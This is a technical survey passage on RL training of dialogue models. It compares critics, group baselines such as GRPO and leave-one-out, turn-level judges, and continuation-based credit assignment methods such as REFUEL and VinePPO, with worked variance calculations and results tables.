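In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that the variance in RLHF is small enough to tolerate. Variance was a serious problem in older work where the policy started from random or weak weights, but a pre-trained and fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible next tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues reasoned that its gradients are therefore fairly stable, and that making them more stable isn't worth the added bias. Removing the critic also saves memory, since PPO can require four models: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point,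 the reward model and the critic.

"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tested how much to rely on the critic by varying the parameter $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation (GAE). At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage relies on the critic's next prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the actual return minus the critic's prediction, so the critic cannot bias the gradient. The experiment trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The model earned more reward with each increase in $\lambda$, up to the unbiased setting of 1.

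This is evidence against bootstrapping, but not against critics in general, because the run with $\lambda = 1$ still subtracted a learned baseline. Another comparison used no learned baseline. The entries below are the percentages of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to a reference text from the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
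| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Full return, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Full return, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, two replies per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out, four replies per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

A running average of past rewards did at least as well as the learned baseline, so the critic brought no visible benefit even as a baseline. The leave-one-out method, which uses the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt, did better still, though it also had more replies per prompt to learn from. PPO's results are somewhat suspect because its Llama model's dialogue replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out with four replies per prompt. That looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the harm done by bootstrapping.

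### What a user changes

The argument assumes a good starting policy and an environment with little randomness. The starting policy is just as good in multi-turn dialogue, but the environment is more random. Within a single reply, the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token. Ahmadian and colleagues rely on this when they treat the whole reply as one action, and they acknowledge that in a highly random environment it is worth accepting some bias to reduce variance. Users add randomness because the same reply can draw thanks from one person and a complaint from another.

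In the clarifying question example, the reward has a variance of 0.25. The choice between asking and answering at once accounts for $0.12^2 = 0.0144$ of it, or about 6%. The rest comes from the user's response and the second reply. When a fixed reward model scores a single reply, by contrast, the reply determines the reward, so all the variance among replies to one prompt comes from the choice that training is meant to improve.

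We therefore can't tell from the 2024 experiment whether a critic helps in conversations. A critic might not do better there, because the randomness that makes sampled rewards noisy also makes the critic's training targets noisier.

### Averages over a group

Without a critic, the baseline has to come from other conversations. Suppose that the policy holds $G$ conversations from the same opening message, with terminal rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The leave-one-out advantage compares each reward with the average of the others:

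$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{LOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(R_i - \bar{R}\big).$$

Within a group, GRPO's advantage, $(R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma_R$, is a constant multiple of the leave-one-out advantage, but the multiple varies between groups. If four conversations out of eight succeed, each success gets +0.57 from leave-one-out and +1 from GRPO. If only one succeeds, it gets +1 from leave-one-out and +2.65 from GRPO. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to openings where nearly all conversations end the same way, which changes what the training optimises as well as how noisy it is.

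The average of a small group is noisy. With a success probability of 0.5 and eight conversations, the average of the other seven has a variance of $0.25/7 \approx 0.036$. The leave-one-out advantage therefore has a variance of 0.286, a modest 14% increase over the 0.25 for a baseline equal to the exact mean. At the second turn of the example, exact state values would reduce the variance to 0.16, so using one baseline for all states adds much more variance than estimating that baseline from only eight conversations.

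Ties are a bigger problem, because if every conversation in a group succeeds or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no gradient. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a tie as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance of success and $G$ is the group size. When $p$ is 0.05, about 66% of groups of eight contain only failures.

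| Conversations per group | Leave-one-out variance, $p = 0.5$ | Groups without a gradient, $p = 0.5$ | Groups without a gradient, $p = 0.05$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.500 | 50% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.333 | 12.5% | 81% |
| 8 | 0.286 | 0.8% | 66% |
| 16 | 0.267 | below 0.01% | 44% |
| 32 | 0.258 | below 0.01% | 19% |

When all eight samples in a group fail, little training signal is lost. Even a baseline equal to the exact mean, 0.05, would give each reply a weight of only −0.05, because eight failures contain little information about what would have worked. The time spent sampling them is still wasted. A critic could recover some signal from the later turns, because its predicted value falls when a conversation comes close to success and then fails. Without a critic, the options are larger groups, easier openings or a graded score.

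Graded scores rarely tie exactly, but near-ties are a problem for GRPO. If two conversations score 0.60 and two score 0.62, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if two had failed completely and two had succeeded. A difference that may be only noise in the judge's scoring then affects training as much as a real one.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Amazon, addressed this for satisfaction with the whole conversation. In *PB-GRPO*, they keep each group's own mean but take the standard deviation from a larger pool of all conversations with simulated users who share a hidden preference, such as for patient listening over advice. If the pooled standard deviation were 0.2, the advantages in the example above would shrink to −0.05 and +0.05.

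The training set has 128 simulated users with 32 hidden preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the users in conversations of up to eight rounds, then rates how well the whole conversation satisfied the preference on a scale from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.70 counts as a success. With 100 new users, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded in 63.8% of conversations after training with the pooled scale, 54.6% after ordinary GRPO, and 38.5% after REINFORCE++, which normalizes over the entire batch.

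These results are preliminary. Each method appears to have had only one training run, and nobody checked the single judge against human ratings. No run used pools of the same size with random membership, so the gain may come from a steadier estimate of the scale rather than from grouping users by preference. The method also still gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage, so it does not help assign credit between turns.

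### Baselines from an earlier attempt

Ties also occur when success is nearly certain. Song and colleagues encountered them in a different kind of multi-turn training, in which a model answers a puzzle or a mathematics problem, receives a written critique from a larger model, and tries again. The aim is to improve first attempts by learning from second ones. If the critique makes second attempts correct 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain only successes. A baseline computed from the second attempts then removes the signal from those groups, even if first attempts are still poor.

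Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts rather than that of the second attempts. This worked clearly better in their tests on logic puzzles and mathematics. They also considered subtracting each first attempt's own reward, so that the weight measures how much that answer improved, but warned that this can raise the variance.

Subtracting a first attempt's own reward from the second attempt's reward can leave more variance than subtracting an average over several first attempts. Suppose first attempts succeed half the time and second attempts 90% of the time, independently. Subtracting the first attempt's own reward gives a variance of $0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34$, while subtracting the average of eight first attempts gives $0.09 + 0.25/8 \approx 0.12$. A positive correlation between the attempts lowers the variance, but the average still does better here. Even if every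 correct first attempt stays correct, the variance is 0.24 with the attempt's own reward and 0.11 with the average. The same problem would arise in a dialogue if one subtracted a noisy early satisfaction score from the final one.

These experiments also show that bias is not always the worse problem for language models. Using second attempts to train first attempts requires a correction, because the critique changes which answers are likely. Full correction removes the bias, but it multiplies the gradient by a ratio of probabilities that can become extremely large over a long answer. Song and colleagues found that dropping the correction made training more stable and the final model better. This bias does not come from a critic, but the result shows that a good starting policy is not enough to control variance.

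### One credit for every turn

Group averages correct for differences between openings, but every reply in a conversation still gets the same credit. If an assistant asks a good question and then botches the answer, GRPO makes both replies less likely. These errors in credit average out over enough conversations, so the method's usefulness depends on how many it needs.

In the one-weight version of the clarifying question example, the average gradient for the opening reply is 0.06, while each conversation contributes either +0.25 or −0.25. It takes about 65 conversations for the estimate to be two standard errors from zero. This number grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so a reply with an advantage of 0.02 instead of 0.12 takes about 2,500. In a long conversation, most replies probably have advantages that small. But training pools conversations from many openings, so the model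 can learn a pattern they share, such as the benefit of asking when a request is vague, without thousands of conversations from any one opening.

Models trained on terminal rewards alone learn something and then tend to stop improving. SocialRL's version of GRPO barely improved on the untrained model, even with turn-level rewards. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using only the final state of a simulated user as the reward. On a scale where 0 is the starting state, 100 is a realistic success and −100 is a clear failure, the model's score rose from −22.4 to −4.9, but it stopped improving after about 80 training steps.

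### Scores for individual turns

One response is to keep the sampled rewards and also have a language model score each turn. This reduces the need to average over many conversations, but the scores reflect the model's judgment of a turn rather than the turn's effect on the outcome.

In emotional support, a judge can estimate after each reply how much support the user still needs. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; code in the MAPO repository) represents a simulated user's needs as a point in three dimensions, where the origin means that no needs remain. The judge moves the point after each reply. The reward for turn $m$ is $r_m = d_{m-1} - d_m$, where $d_m$ is the distance from the origin after that turn. Without a discount, the intermediate distances cancel, so the return from turn $m$ is $d_{m-1} - d_M$, where $M$ is the final turn.

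The plain GRPO baseline in this work credits every reply with the total progress, $d_0 - d_M$. The return from turn $m$ leaves out the progress made before that turn, which the reply could not have affected. MICA compares this return only with the returns at the same turn in the other conversations from that opening, and averages the result with a normalized immediate reward:

$$\hat{A}_m = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G_m - \mu_m}{\sigma_m} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r_m - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

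Here $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns at turn $m$, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of the immediate rewards at all turns of all conversations in the group.

The return-based part is unbiased apart from its scaling and the usual small-group effects. It is still noisy because the conversations are in different states by turn $m$, and a separate mean for each turn does not account for that. There are also few conversations to compare, since a group starts with four and some end early. When two remain, the normalization gives them +1 and −1 however close their returns are, and a single remaining conversation gets no turn-level signal.

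The immediate reward adds bias because $r_m$ is also part of $G_m$, so it counts twice while later rewards count once. The imbalance is probably larger in practice, because returns usually vary more than single rewards and the division by $\sigma_m$ shrinks them more. A reply that enables later progress therefore gets too little credit. Zhang and colleagues also use a discount of 0.95, so progress 14 turns later counts for about half.

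The trained models were tested on EMPA, a set of 30 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays and judges the user. The scores are averages over three seeds.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| GRPO on total progress | 28.2 | 33.7 |
| Returns normalized at each turn | 54.5 | 36.1 |
| Immediate rewards only | 50.8 | 38.5 |
| Both (MICA) | 58.2 | 41.5 |

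With Qwen2.5-7B, giving each turn its own return accounts for almost all of MICA's lead over GRPO, without a critic or extra weight on immediate rewards. With Qwen3-8B, the same change adds only 2.4 points, and the reason for the difference is unclear. MICA also beat GRPO with larger models, scoring 84.2 to GRPO's 73.6 with Qwen3-32B.

Immediate rewards alone did nearly as well as returns for one model and better for the other. So on this benchmark, a policy can do well by making each reply as comforting as possible, and the bias against preparatory replies does little harm. It could do much more harm in a negotiation or a technical support case, where a useful question may bring no visible progress for several turns.

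Training still required a lot of compute without a critic. A judge with 235 billion parameters needed about 30 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors to score the conversations from a single training step for the smaller models, which also trained on eight A100s. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks don't provide such dense feedback. In their experiments, the choice of judge mattered little, since replacing it with either of two other models changed the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points.

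Zhu and colleagues add turn scores in a way that is meant to leave the outcome signal alone. Their simulator tracks the user's negative emotion and the relationship with the assistant, each from 0 to 100, in scenarios that range from comforting someone to refusing an unreasonable demand. The turn score $p_m$ is the average improvement on the two scales, divided by 100. The advantage is

$$\hat{A}_m = \hat{A}^{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\,(p_m - \bar{p}),$$

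where $\hat{A}^{\text{GRPO}}$ comes from the final outcome, $\bar{p}$ is the average turn score in the same conversation and $\alpha$ is 15. Because the added terms sum to zero over the conversation, they shift credit between turns without raising or lowering the total.

The turn adjustments sum to zero, but this does not make the gradient unbiased. Suppose a successful two-turn conversation has a GRPO advantage of +1. The first turn is a clarifying question that leaves the user's state unchanged, and the second is the answer it makes possible, which improves both scales by 10 points. The turn scores are 0 and 0.1, so the question's advantage becomes $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ and the answer's becomes 1.75. If the answer had improved both scales by 20 points, the question's advantage would have been −0.5, so the question would have been penalized for leading to a better answer. In general, progress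 at a later turn raises the mean $\bar{p}$, which lowers the advantage of the earlier replies that helped bring it about.

Despite this, the full method took Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4, compared with −4.9 for the final outcome alone. Without the centring, the score was +10.0. Zhu and colleagues explain that once conversations go well on average, uncentred scores reinforce every reply, including poor ones. They also set a minimum of 0.1 on the standard deviation in GRPO's formula to deal with the near-ties described above. Removing that minimum lowered the score to +14.4. The same simulator supplies both the turn scores and the outcome, so the model could in principle have learned its quirks. But with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, the trained model scored +16.6, up from −23.7.

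In both of these methods the judge scores each turn as it happens. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) labels replies only after the conversation ends. GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and gives each reply a share, between 0 and 1, of the credit for the final score. The reply's label is this share multiplied by the final score. A reward model learns to predict the labels from the conversation up to and including the reply, and GRPO trains the policy on single replies scored by this model.

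The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the harder social scenarios. GPT-4o scored goal achievement from 0 to 10, and the conversation partner was a model trained to imitate GPT-4o.

| Training | Goal achievement |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of GPT-4o, no rewards | 6.76 |
| Full final score as the label for every reply | 5.61 |
| Final score split among the replies, shares adding up to 1 | 6.74 |
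| Independent share for each reply | 7.21 |
| The same, plus scores for relationship and knowledge seeking | 7.81 |

Sotopia-RL's reward model can act as a critic, though it doesn't train alongside the policy. In one version, the label for every reply is the final score, so a model that minimises the squared error learns an action value, the average final score given the state and the reply. But these values apply to the GPT-4o conversations in the training data, not to those of the policy in training. This version did worst of all, which fits the complaint that a critic can be systematically wrong, although a critic that kept learning from the current policy might have done better.

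Labels are better when the judge sees how the conversation ended. Training reached a score of 7.81 when GPT-4o saw the whole conversation, compared with 6.69 when it saw only the conversation up to the reply being judged. But hindsight also introduces bias. A judge that knows a negotiation succeeded can easily credit a confident remark just before the agreement, whether or not the remark made a difference, and collecting more conversations would not correct this. The final gain may also partly reflect biases in how GPT-4o scores conversations. Adding the scores for relationship and knowledge seeking raised goal achievement by 0.60 according to GPT-4o, which had also written the labels, but by only 0.09, from 5.80 to 5.89, according to the human raters in Yu and colleagues' study.

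## The case for several continuations from the same point

A judge that reads a finished conversation can only guess whether a particular reply made a difference. A more direct test is to go back to the point before that reply, try a different one, and see how the conversation ends. This is impossible with people but easy in training, because the dialogue state is text. The training procedure reloads the transcript up to the user message before the reply, the policy writes a new reply, and the policy and a user simulator finish the conversation.

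Continuations from the same state share all earlier turns, so those turns cannot explain a difference in their terminal rewards. Comparing the rewards therefore assigns credit to a single turn without a critic or a separate rating of that turn. The simulated user must also resume from the same state. The user's goal is usually in the simulator's instructions, which the procedure can reuse. If the simulator also tracks the user's mood or beliefs outside the transcript, the procedure must save and restore that record.

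### REFUEL: a regression on pairs of replies

Gao and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called REFUEL. It starts from a common compromise, in which the new policy $\pi'$ should favour replies with high action values but stay close to the current policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi).$$

The parameter $\eta$ controls how far the policy may move. The best $\pi'$ has a known form, which multiplies each reply's current probability by a factor that grows with its value:

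$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^\pi(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible reply, which is hopeless. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \ln Z(s)\right].$$

A second reply $a'$ in the same state has the same $Z(s)$, so subtracting its equation removes the term:

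$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - \ln \frac{\pi'(a' \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}\right] = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a').$$

The right-hand side is still unknown, but two continuations give an estimate of it. Let the current policy finish one conversation after $a$ and another, independently, after $a'$, with terminal rewards $R$ and $R'$. By the definition of the action value,

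$$\mathbb{E}[R - R' \mid s, a, a'] = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a').$$

REFUEL therefore puts $R - R'$ in place of the difference in $Q$ and chooses the new policy by least squares, minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - \ln \frac{\pi'(a' \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2 .$$

Least squares estimates the average of a noisy target, so the random variation between conversations averages out if there are enough pairs. In the clarifying question example, the true difference between asking and answering at once is $0.62 - 0.38 = 0.24$. With $\eta = 1$, a perfect fit multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.24} \approx 1.27$, which raises the probability of asking from 0.50 to 0.56.

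The policy's log-probabilities replace the critic, so there is no second model to store or train. The regression is also easier than a critic's task, because terms that depend only on the state cancel. The policy can learn that asking is worth 0.24 more than answering without learning whether the opening state is worth 0.5 or 0.9. Gao and colleagues prove that, if the regression is accurate on average, some policy produced during training does nearly as well as any policy whose states and replies the training data cover.

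### The test of REFUEL

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns that opened with prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, and an existing reward model scored each whole conversation. To make a pair of conversations, the procedure had the policy complete one, picked a turn from it at random, reloaded the transcript at that point and had the policy continue to the same length.

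GPT-4 compared the trained models' conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B on 500 test prompts. The three baselines in the table use the same kind of regression as REFUEL, but differ from it in whether the transcripts come from the policy's own conversations or from the dataset, and in which turns they train on.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average win rate (%) |
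| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REFUEL (own conversations, any turn) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Own conversations, last turn only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Logged conversations, any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Logged conversations, last turn only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

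REFUEL had the highest average of the trained models, 56.6% against 54.2% for the best baseline. It led from the third turn onwards but was behind several baselines at the first. One would expect this from a method that allows a less impressive opening for the sake of later turns. It also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at turns four and five, though not on average.

The lead is small relative to the noise. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and the average over turns is only somewhat more precise because the five turns come from the same conversations. Comparing the rows is more informative than ranking them. Training on every turn rather than only the last added 2.4 points, and using the policy's own conversations instead of logged ones added about as much.

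The second of these effects, that of where the continuations start, was much larger in another experiment, in which the user's messages came from the dataset and did not react to the assistant. On UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model, while the version that started from logged transcripts won only 34.4%. That is worse than no training, although this version did well on a second dataset.

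Gao and colleagues did not compare REFUEL with PPO, because PPO's additional value network needs too much memory. Their results therefore don't show whether paired continuations work better than a critic.

### Unbiased but imprecise

A single pair says very little about which reply is better. In the example, the conversation that opens with a question succeeds with probability 0.62 and the other with probability 0.38. The pair favours asking with probability $0.62 \times 0.62 \approx 0.38$, favours answering with probability $0.38 \times 0.38 \approx 0.14$, and ties the rest of the time. The variance of the difference is

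$$0.62 \times 0.38 + 0.38 \times 0.62 = 0.471,$$

so its standard deviation is 0.69, almost three times the true difference of 0.24. For the standard error to fall to half the difference, 0.12, the number of pairs must be

$$n = \frac{0.471}{0.12^2} \approx 33 .$$

The 33 pairs require 66 conversations, about as many as it takes to detect the same effect with ordinary whole-conversation rewards and a constant baseline. REFUEL would need more, because it samples the two replies independently, and half of its pairs would contain two questions or two immediate answers. If the difference between the replies were 0.04 instead of 0.24, the same precision would take about 1,250 pairs. As with group averages, training can pool pairs from many conversations, so it does not need 33 pairs for every state.

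Reloading the transcript changes nothing at the first turn, since all conversations from one opening message already share that state. It helps at later turns, once conversations have diverged. In the example, two conversations at the second turn may be in different states, and the difference between their rewards has a variance of $2 \times 0.25 = 0.50$. If both continue from the same state, the variance is $2 \times 0.16 = 0.32$. Starting from the same state removes the variation between states, as a critic would, but the randomness within each continuation remains.

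### VinePPO: averaging continuations at every step

The obvious remedy for a noisy estimate is more continuations. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, applied it to mathematics problems, where a model writes a solution in several steps and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO and replaces the critic with averages:

1. The policy writes a complete solution.
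2. From the start of each step in that solution, the policy writes $K$ further solutions, all the way to the end.
3. The average reward of these $K$ continuations is the estimated value $\hat V(s_m)$ of the state at that step.
4. The advantage of a step is $\hat V(s_{m+1}) - \hat V(s_m)$, and for the last step it is $R - \hat V(s_M)$. Every token in the step gets this advantage.

The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy trains only on the original solution. The policy gradient estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations $K \geq 1$, and $K$ affects only the noise and the compute required.

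At the second turn of the clarifying question example, the mean square of the weight on the reply is $0.16\,(1 + 1/K)$. With $K = 1$ this is 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for a constant baseline. With $K = 2$ it is 0.24, and with $K = 4$ it is 0.20, the same as for a critic whose predictions are off by 0.2. The average of $K$ continuations is more accurate than a critic with a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ once $K$ exceeds $0.16/\epsilon^2$, so matching a critic with an error of 0.1 would take 16 continuations from every state.

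Users' randomness makes dialogue harder than mathematics at the first turn. With $K$ continuations, the estimated advantage of the opening reply has a mean square of $0.09 + 0.41/K$. Most of the 0.09 comes from the user's response, so a larger $K$ cannot remove it. Starting the continuations right after the reply fixes this, because the simulator then writes a new user response each time.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on a set of competition problems and a set of primary-school problems. All methods trained on 64 solutions per problem, and VinePPO used the settings of a carefully tuned version of PPO. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out training. Its iterations were generally slower, but it needed fewer of them and matched the other methods' best results up to three times faster. The researchers attribute this to PPO's critic,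 which they found inaccurate.

### What the continuations cost

Suppose that a conversation has $M$ turns, and that the policy writes $K$ continuations from every state, each at most $w$ turns deep. The number of replies it must generate is

$$N = M + K\left(wM - \frac{w(w-1)}{2}\right).$$

When every continuation runs to the end, $w = M$ and this becomes $M + K M (M+1)/2$, so the number of generated turns grows with the square of the conversation's length. Starting from only a few randomly chosen turns requires generating far fewer, since each continuation averages $(M+1)/2$ turns.

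| Scheme | Replies, 10-turn conversation | Replies, 30-turn conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One conversation | 10 | 30 |
| One extra continuation from a random turn | 15.5 | 45.5 |
| Three extra continuations from each of two random turns | 43 | 123 |
| Four continuations from every turn, at most three turns deep | 118 | 378 |
| Four continuations from every turn, to the end | 230 | 1,890 |

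The simulator has to write nearly as many user messages, and each continuation needs its own reward. The table also assumes that continuations do not branch again. Trying two replies at every turn of every branch would produce 1,024 endings after ten turns.

Using the same number of replies for more ordinary conversations instead often reduces gradient noise further. In the two-turn example, sampling four continuations from each state raises the number of replies from 2 to 14 and reduces the sum of the mean squares at the two turns from 0.50 to 0.39. Seven ordinary conversations also take 14 replies, and averaging their gradients reduces the noise from 0.50 to 0.07.

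One likely reason VinePPO saved time is that its continuations require only text generation, whereas training on more solutions would also require more gradient computation. Generation is fast, at up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor. Another likely reason is that VinePPO scored higher on test problems for a given accuracy on the training problems, which is useful when there are few hard problems with checkable answers. Dialogue training benefits less from fast generation because a simulator, often a much larger model, must respond at every turn and a judge may have to score every ending.

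It also helps to start from states where success is uncertain, because continuations from the same state then seldom all get the same result. On competition problems, most steps hardly changed the chance of a correct solution, so most continuations only showed that a step had made little difference.

Given a fixed number of continuations from one state, it is usually better to try many replies once than a few replies repeatedly. With $G$ replies and $N$ continuations of each, the variance of an average over the group is

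$$\frac{\text{variance between replies}}{G} + \frac{\text{variance within replies}}{GN}.$$

If the total $GN$ is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and the first is smallest when $N = 1$. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) used $N = 1$ to train a model that advises an AI agent in the middle of a task. At one random step per task, the advisor writes 16 pieces of advice, and the agent finishes the task once with each, with the final outcome as the only reward. On questions that require combining several documents, the agent's success rate rose from 21.6% without advice to 46.9% with the trained advisor. One continuation per piece of advice was evidently enough when training covered many tasks.

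### CollabLLM: stopping early

One way to reduce the computation is to look only a few turns ahead. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by sampling continuations of the conversation, each at most $w$ further turns long, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a particular goal. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. Each score combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

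Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks in which the simulated user wants a document, a program or the solution to a mathematics problem. They used the scores as rewards for PPO and to choose the pairs of better and worse replies that direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on.

| Model | Documents (similarity to target) | Programs that pass tests (%) | Correct solutions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
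| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Same, with a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| DPO on fresh conversations | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement in task performance of 18.5% relative to the prompted model. In absolute terms, DPO gained between 1.8 and 4 points. Judged interactivity rose more, for example from 62 to 92 out of 100 on documents.

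The main table includes no model trained on immediate rewards, but a separate experiment on documents does. Looking one, two or three turns ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity than scoring the reply alone, and longer windows were generally better than shorter ones. No continuation in this study ran to the end of the conversation, so it is unclear how much a three-turn window loses.

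Stopping early can introduce a bias, because the score then describes an unfinished conversation. Suppose that training scores the opening reply in the clarifying question example with no further turns. A question has solved nothing yet, so it scores 0, while an immediate answer without the missing detail succeeds with probability 0.2. The estimated difference between asking and answering is therefore −0.2, although the true difference is +0.24, and more samples would only narrow the estimate around the wrong value. One more turn would correct this here, but in a longer task the benefit of a question might not appear until after the scored turns end. Stopping early works better for documents, because there is usually a current draft to score, whereas a support case may look equally unresolved until the last turn.

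### ProAct: a cheaster stand-in for the policy

*ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps long continuations but replaces the policy that plays them. The paper studies two games rather than dialogue. In 2048 the player merges numbered tiles, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets. The paper's 4-billion-parameter language model takes three to six seconds to choose one move, so averaging over many of the model's own games would take far too long. A program that plays random moves can finish more than 1,000 games of 2048 in under three seconds.

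ProAct's Monte Carlo critic estimates the value of a position as the average return of 1,000 random continuations, which in the main runs lasted up to 1,000 moves in 2048 and 200 in Sokoban. The estimate has little noise, but it is the value of the position for a random player. In the clarifying question example, suppose the stand-in that plays the continuations cannot use the missing detail and succeeds with probability 0.2 whether the model asks the question or answers immediately. The two choices then have the same expected return under the stand-in, however many continuations it plays.

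When training began from the original model, PPO with the Monte Carlo critic beat PPO without it on all five modified versions of the games. But when training began from a model that had already learned from search results, PPO without the critic did better on both versions of 2048, scoring 6,249 points to 5,818 on one of them.

More continuations did not always help. In 2048, 10 continuations per position worked worse than immediate rewards alone, while 100 and 1,000 worked better. In Sokoban, 10 worked better than 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues suggest that random play rarely solves a puzzle, so averaging over many attempts makes all moves look alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version of GRPO in this test divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Perhaps a competent player gains little from an accurate estimate of how a random player would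 do.

Dialogue has no equivalent of a fast random player, because random replies would not make a conversation. A small language model could replace the policy, but it would introduce the same kind of bias, and the simulated user would still have to respond.

### Continuations that train a critic

Continuations can also provide training data for a critic. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for emotional support, requests for donations and price negotiation. At each turn the policy picks a strategy, such as asking for information or proposing a price, from a fixed list and then writes a reply that carries it out.

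The critic predicts the terminal reward before the policy picks a strategy, $V(s)$, and again after it picks strategy $k$ but before it writes the reply, $U(s,k)$. The policy holds one main conversation per scenario, and the procedure branches from two turns in that conversation, or four in emotional support. Each of these turns has two strategies, with two differently worded replies per strategy. The main conversation supplies one of the four combinations, so the other three need new continuations. This makes 7 or 13 conversations per scenario, each running to its natural end or to a limit of 30 turns.

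The two parts of a reply then receive separate advantages:

$$\hat A^{\text{strategy}} = \bar R_k - V(s), \qquad \hat A^{\text{wording}} = R - U(s,k),$$

where $R$ is the reward of the main conversation and $\bar R_k$ is the average over the two wordings of its strategy. At turns without branches, $\bar R_k$ is just $R$. The extra continuations also teach the critic how strategies that the main conversation did not use would have turned out. The policy itself trains only on the main conversation.

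This critic serves only as a baseline for the rewards that conversations actually received, so its errors add noise but no bias, apart from the effects of PPO's clipping. The procedure also picks the branching turns before the reply or the outcome is known. Otherwise it might pick too many turns from conversations that went badly, and the main conversation would no longer be a fair sample of what follows from the branching point.

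Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on two A100 GPUs. For the emotional support task, 250 training steps with 10 scenarios each required 32,500 conversations, of which only 2,500 were main conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated the users and judged the results. The table gives the average terminal reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 100 test scenarios per task.

| Training | Emotional support | Donation | Negotiation |
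| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of example dialogues only | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Full method | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |
| Critic cannot see the simulated user's beliefs and mood | 0.605 | 0.440 | 0.477 |
| One shared value instead of $V$ and $U$ | 0.549 | 0.380 | 0.389 |

The full method improved on imitation in all three tasks and came close to the best systems built on GPT-5.5. But some of the gains were small. In the donation task, the difference was four successful conversations out of 100, which could easily be chance.

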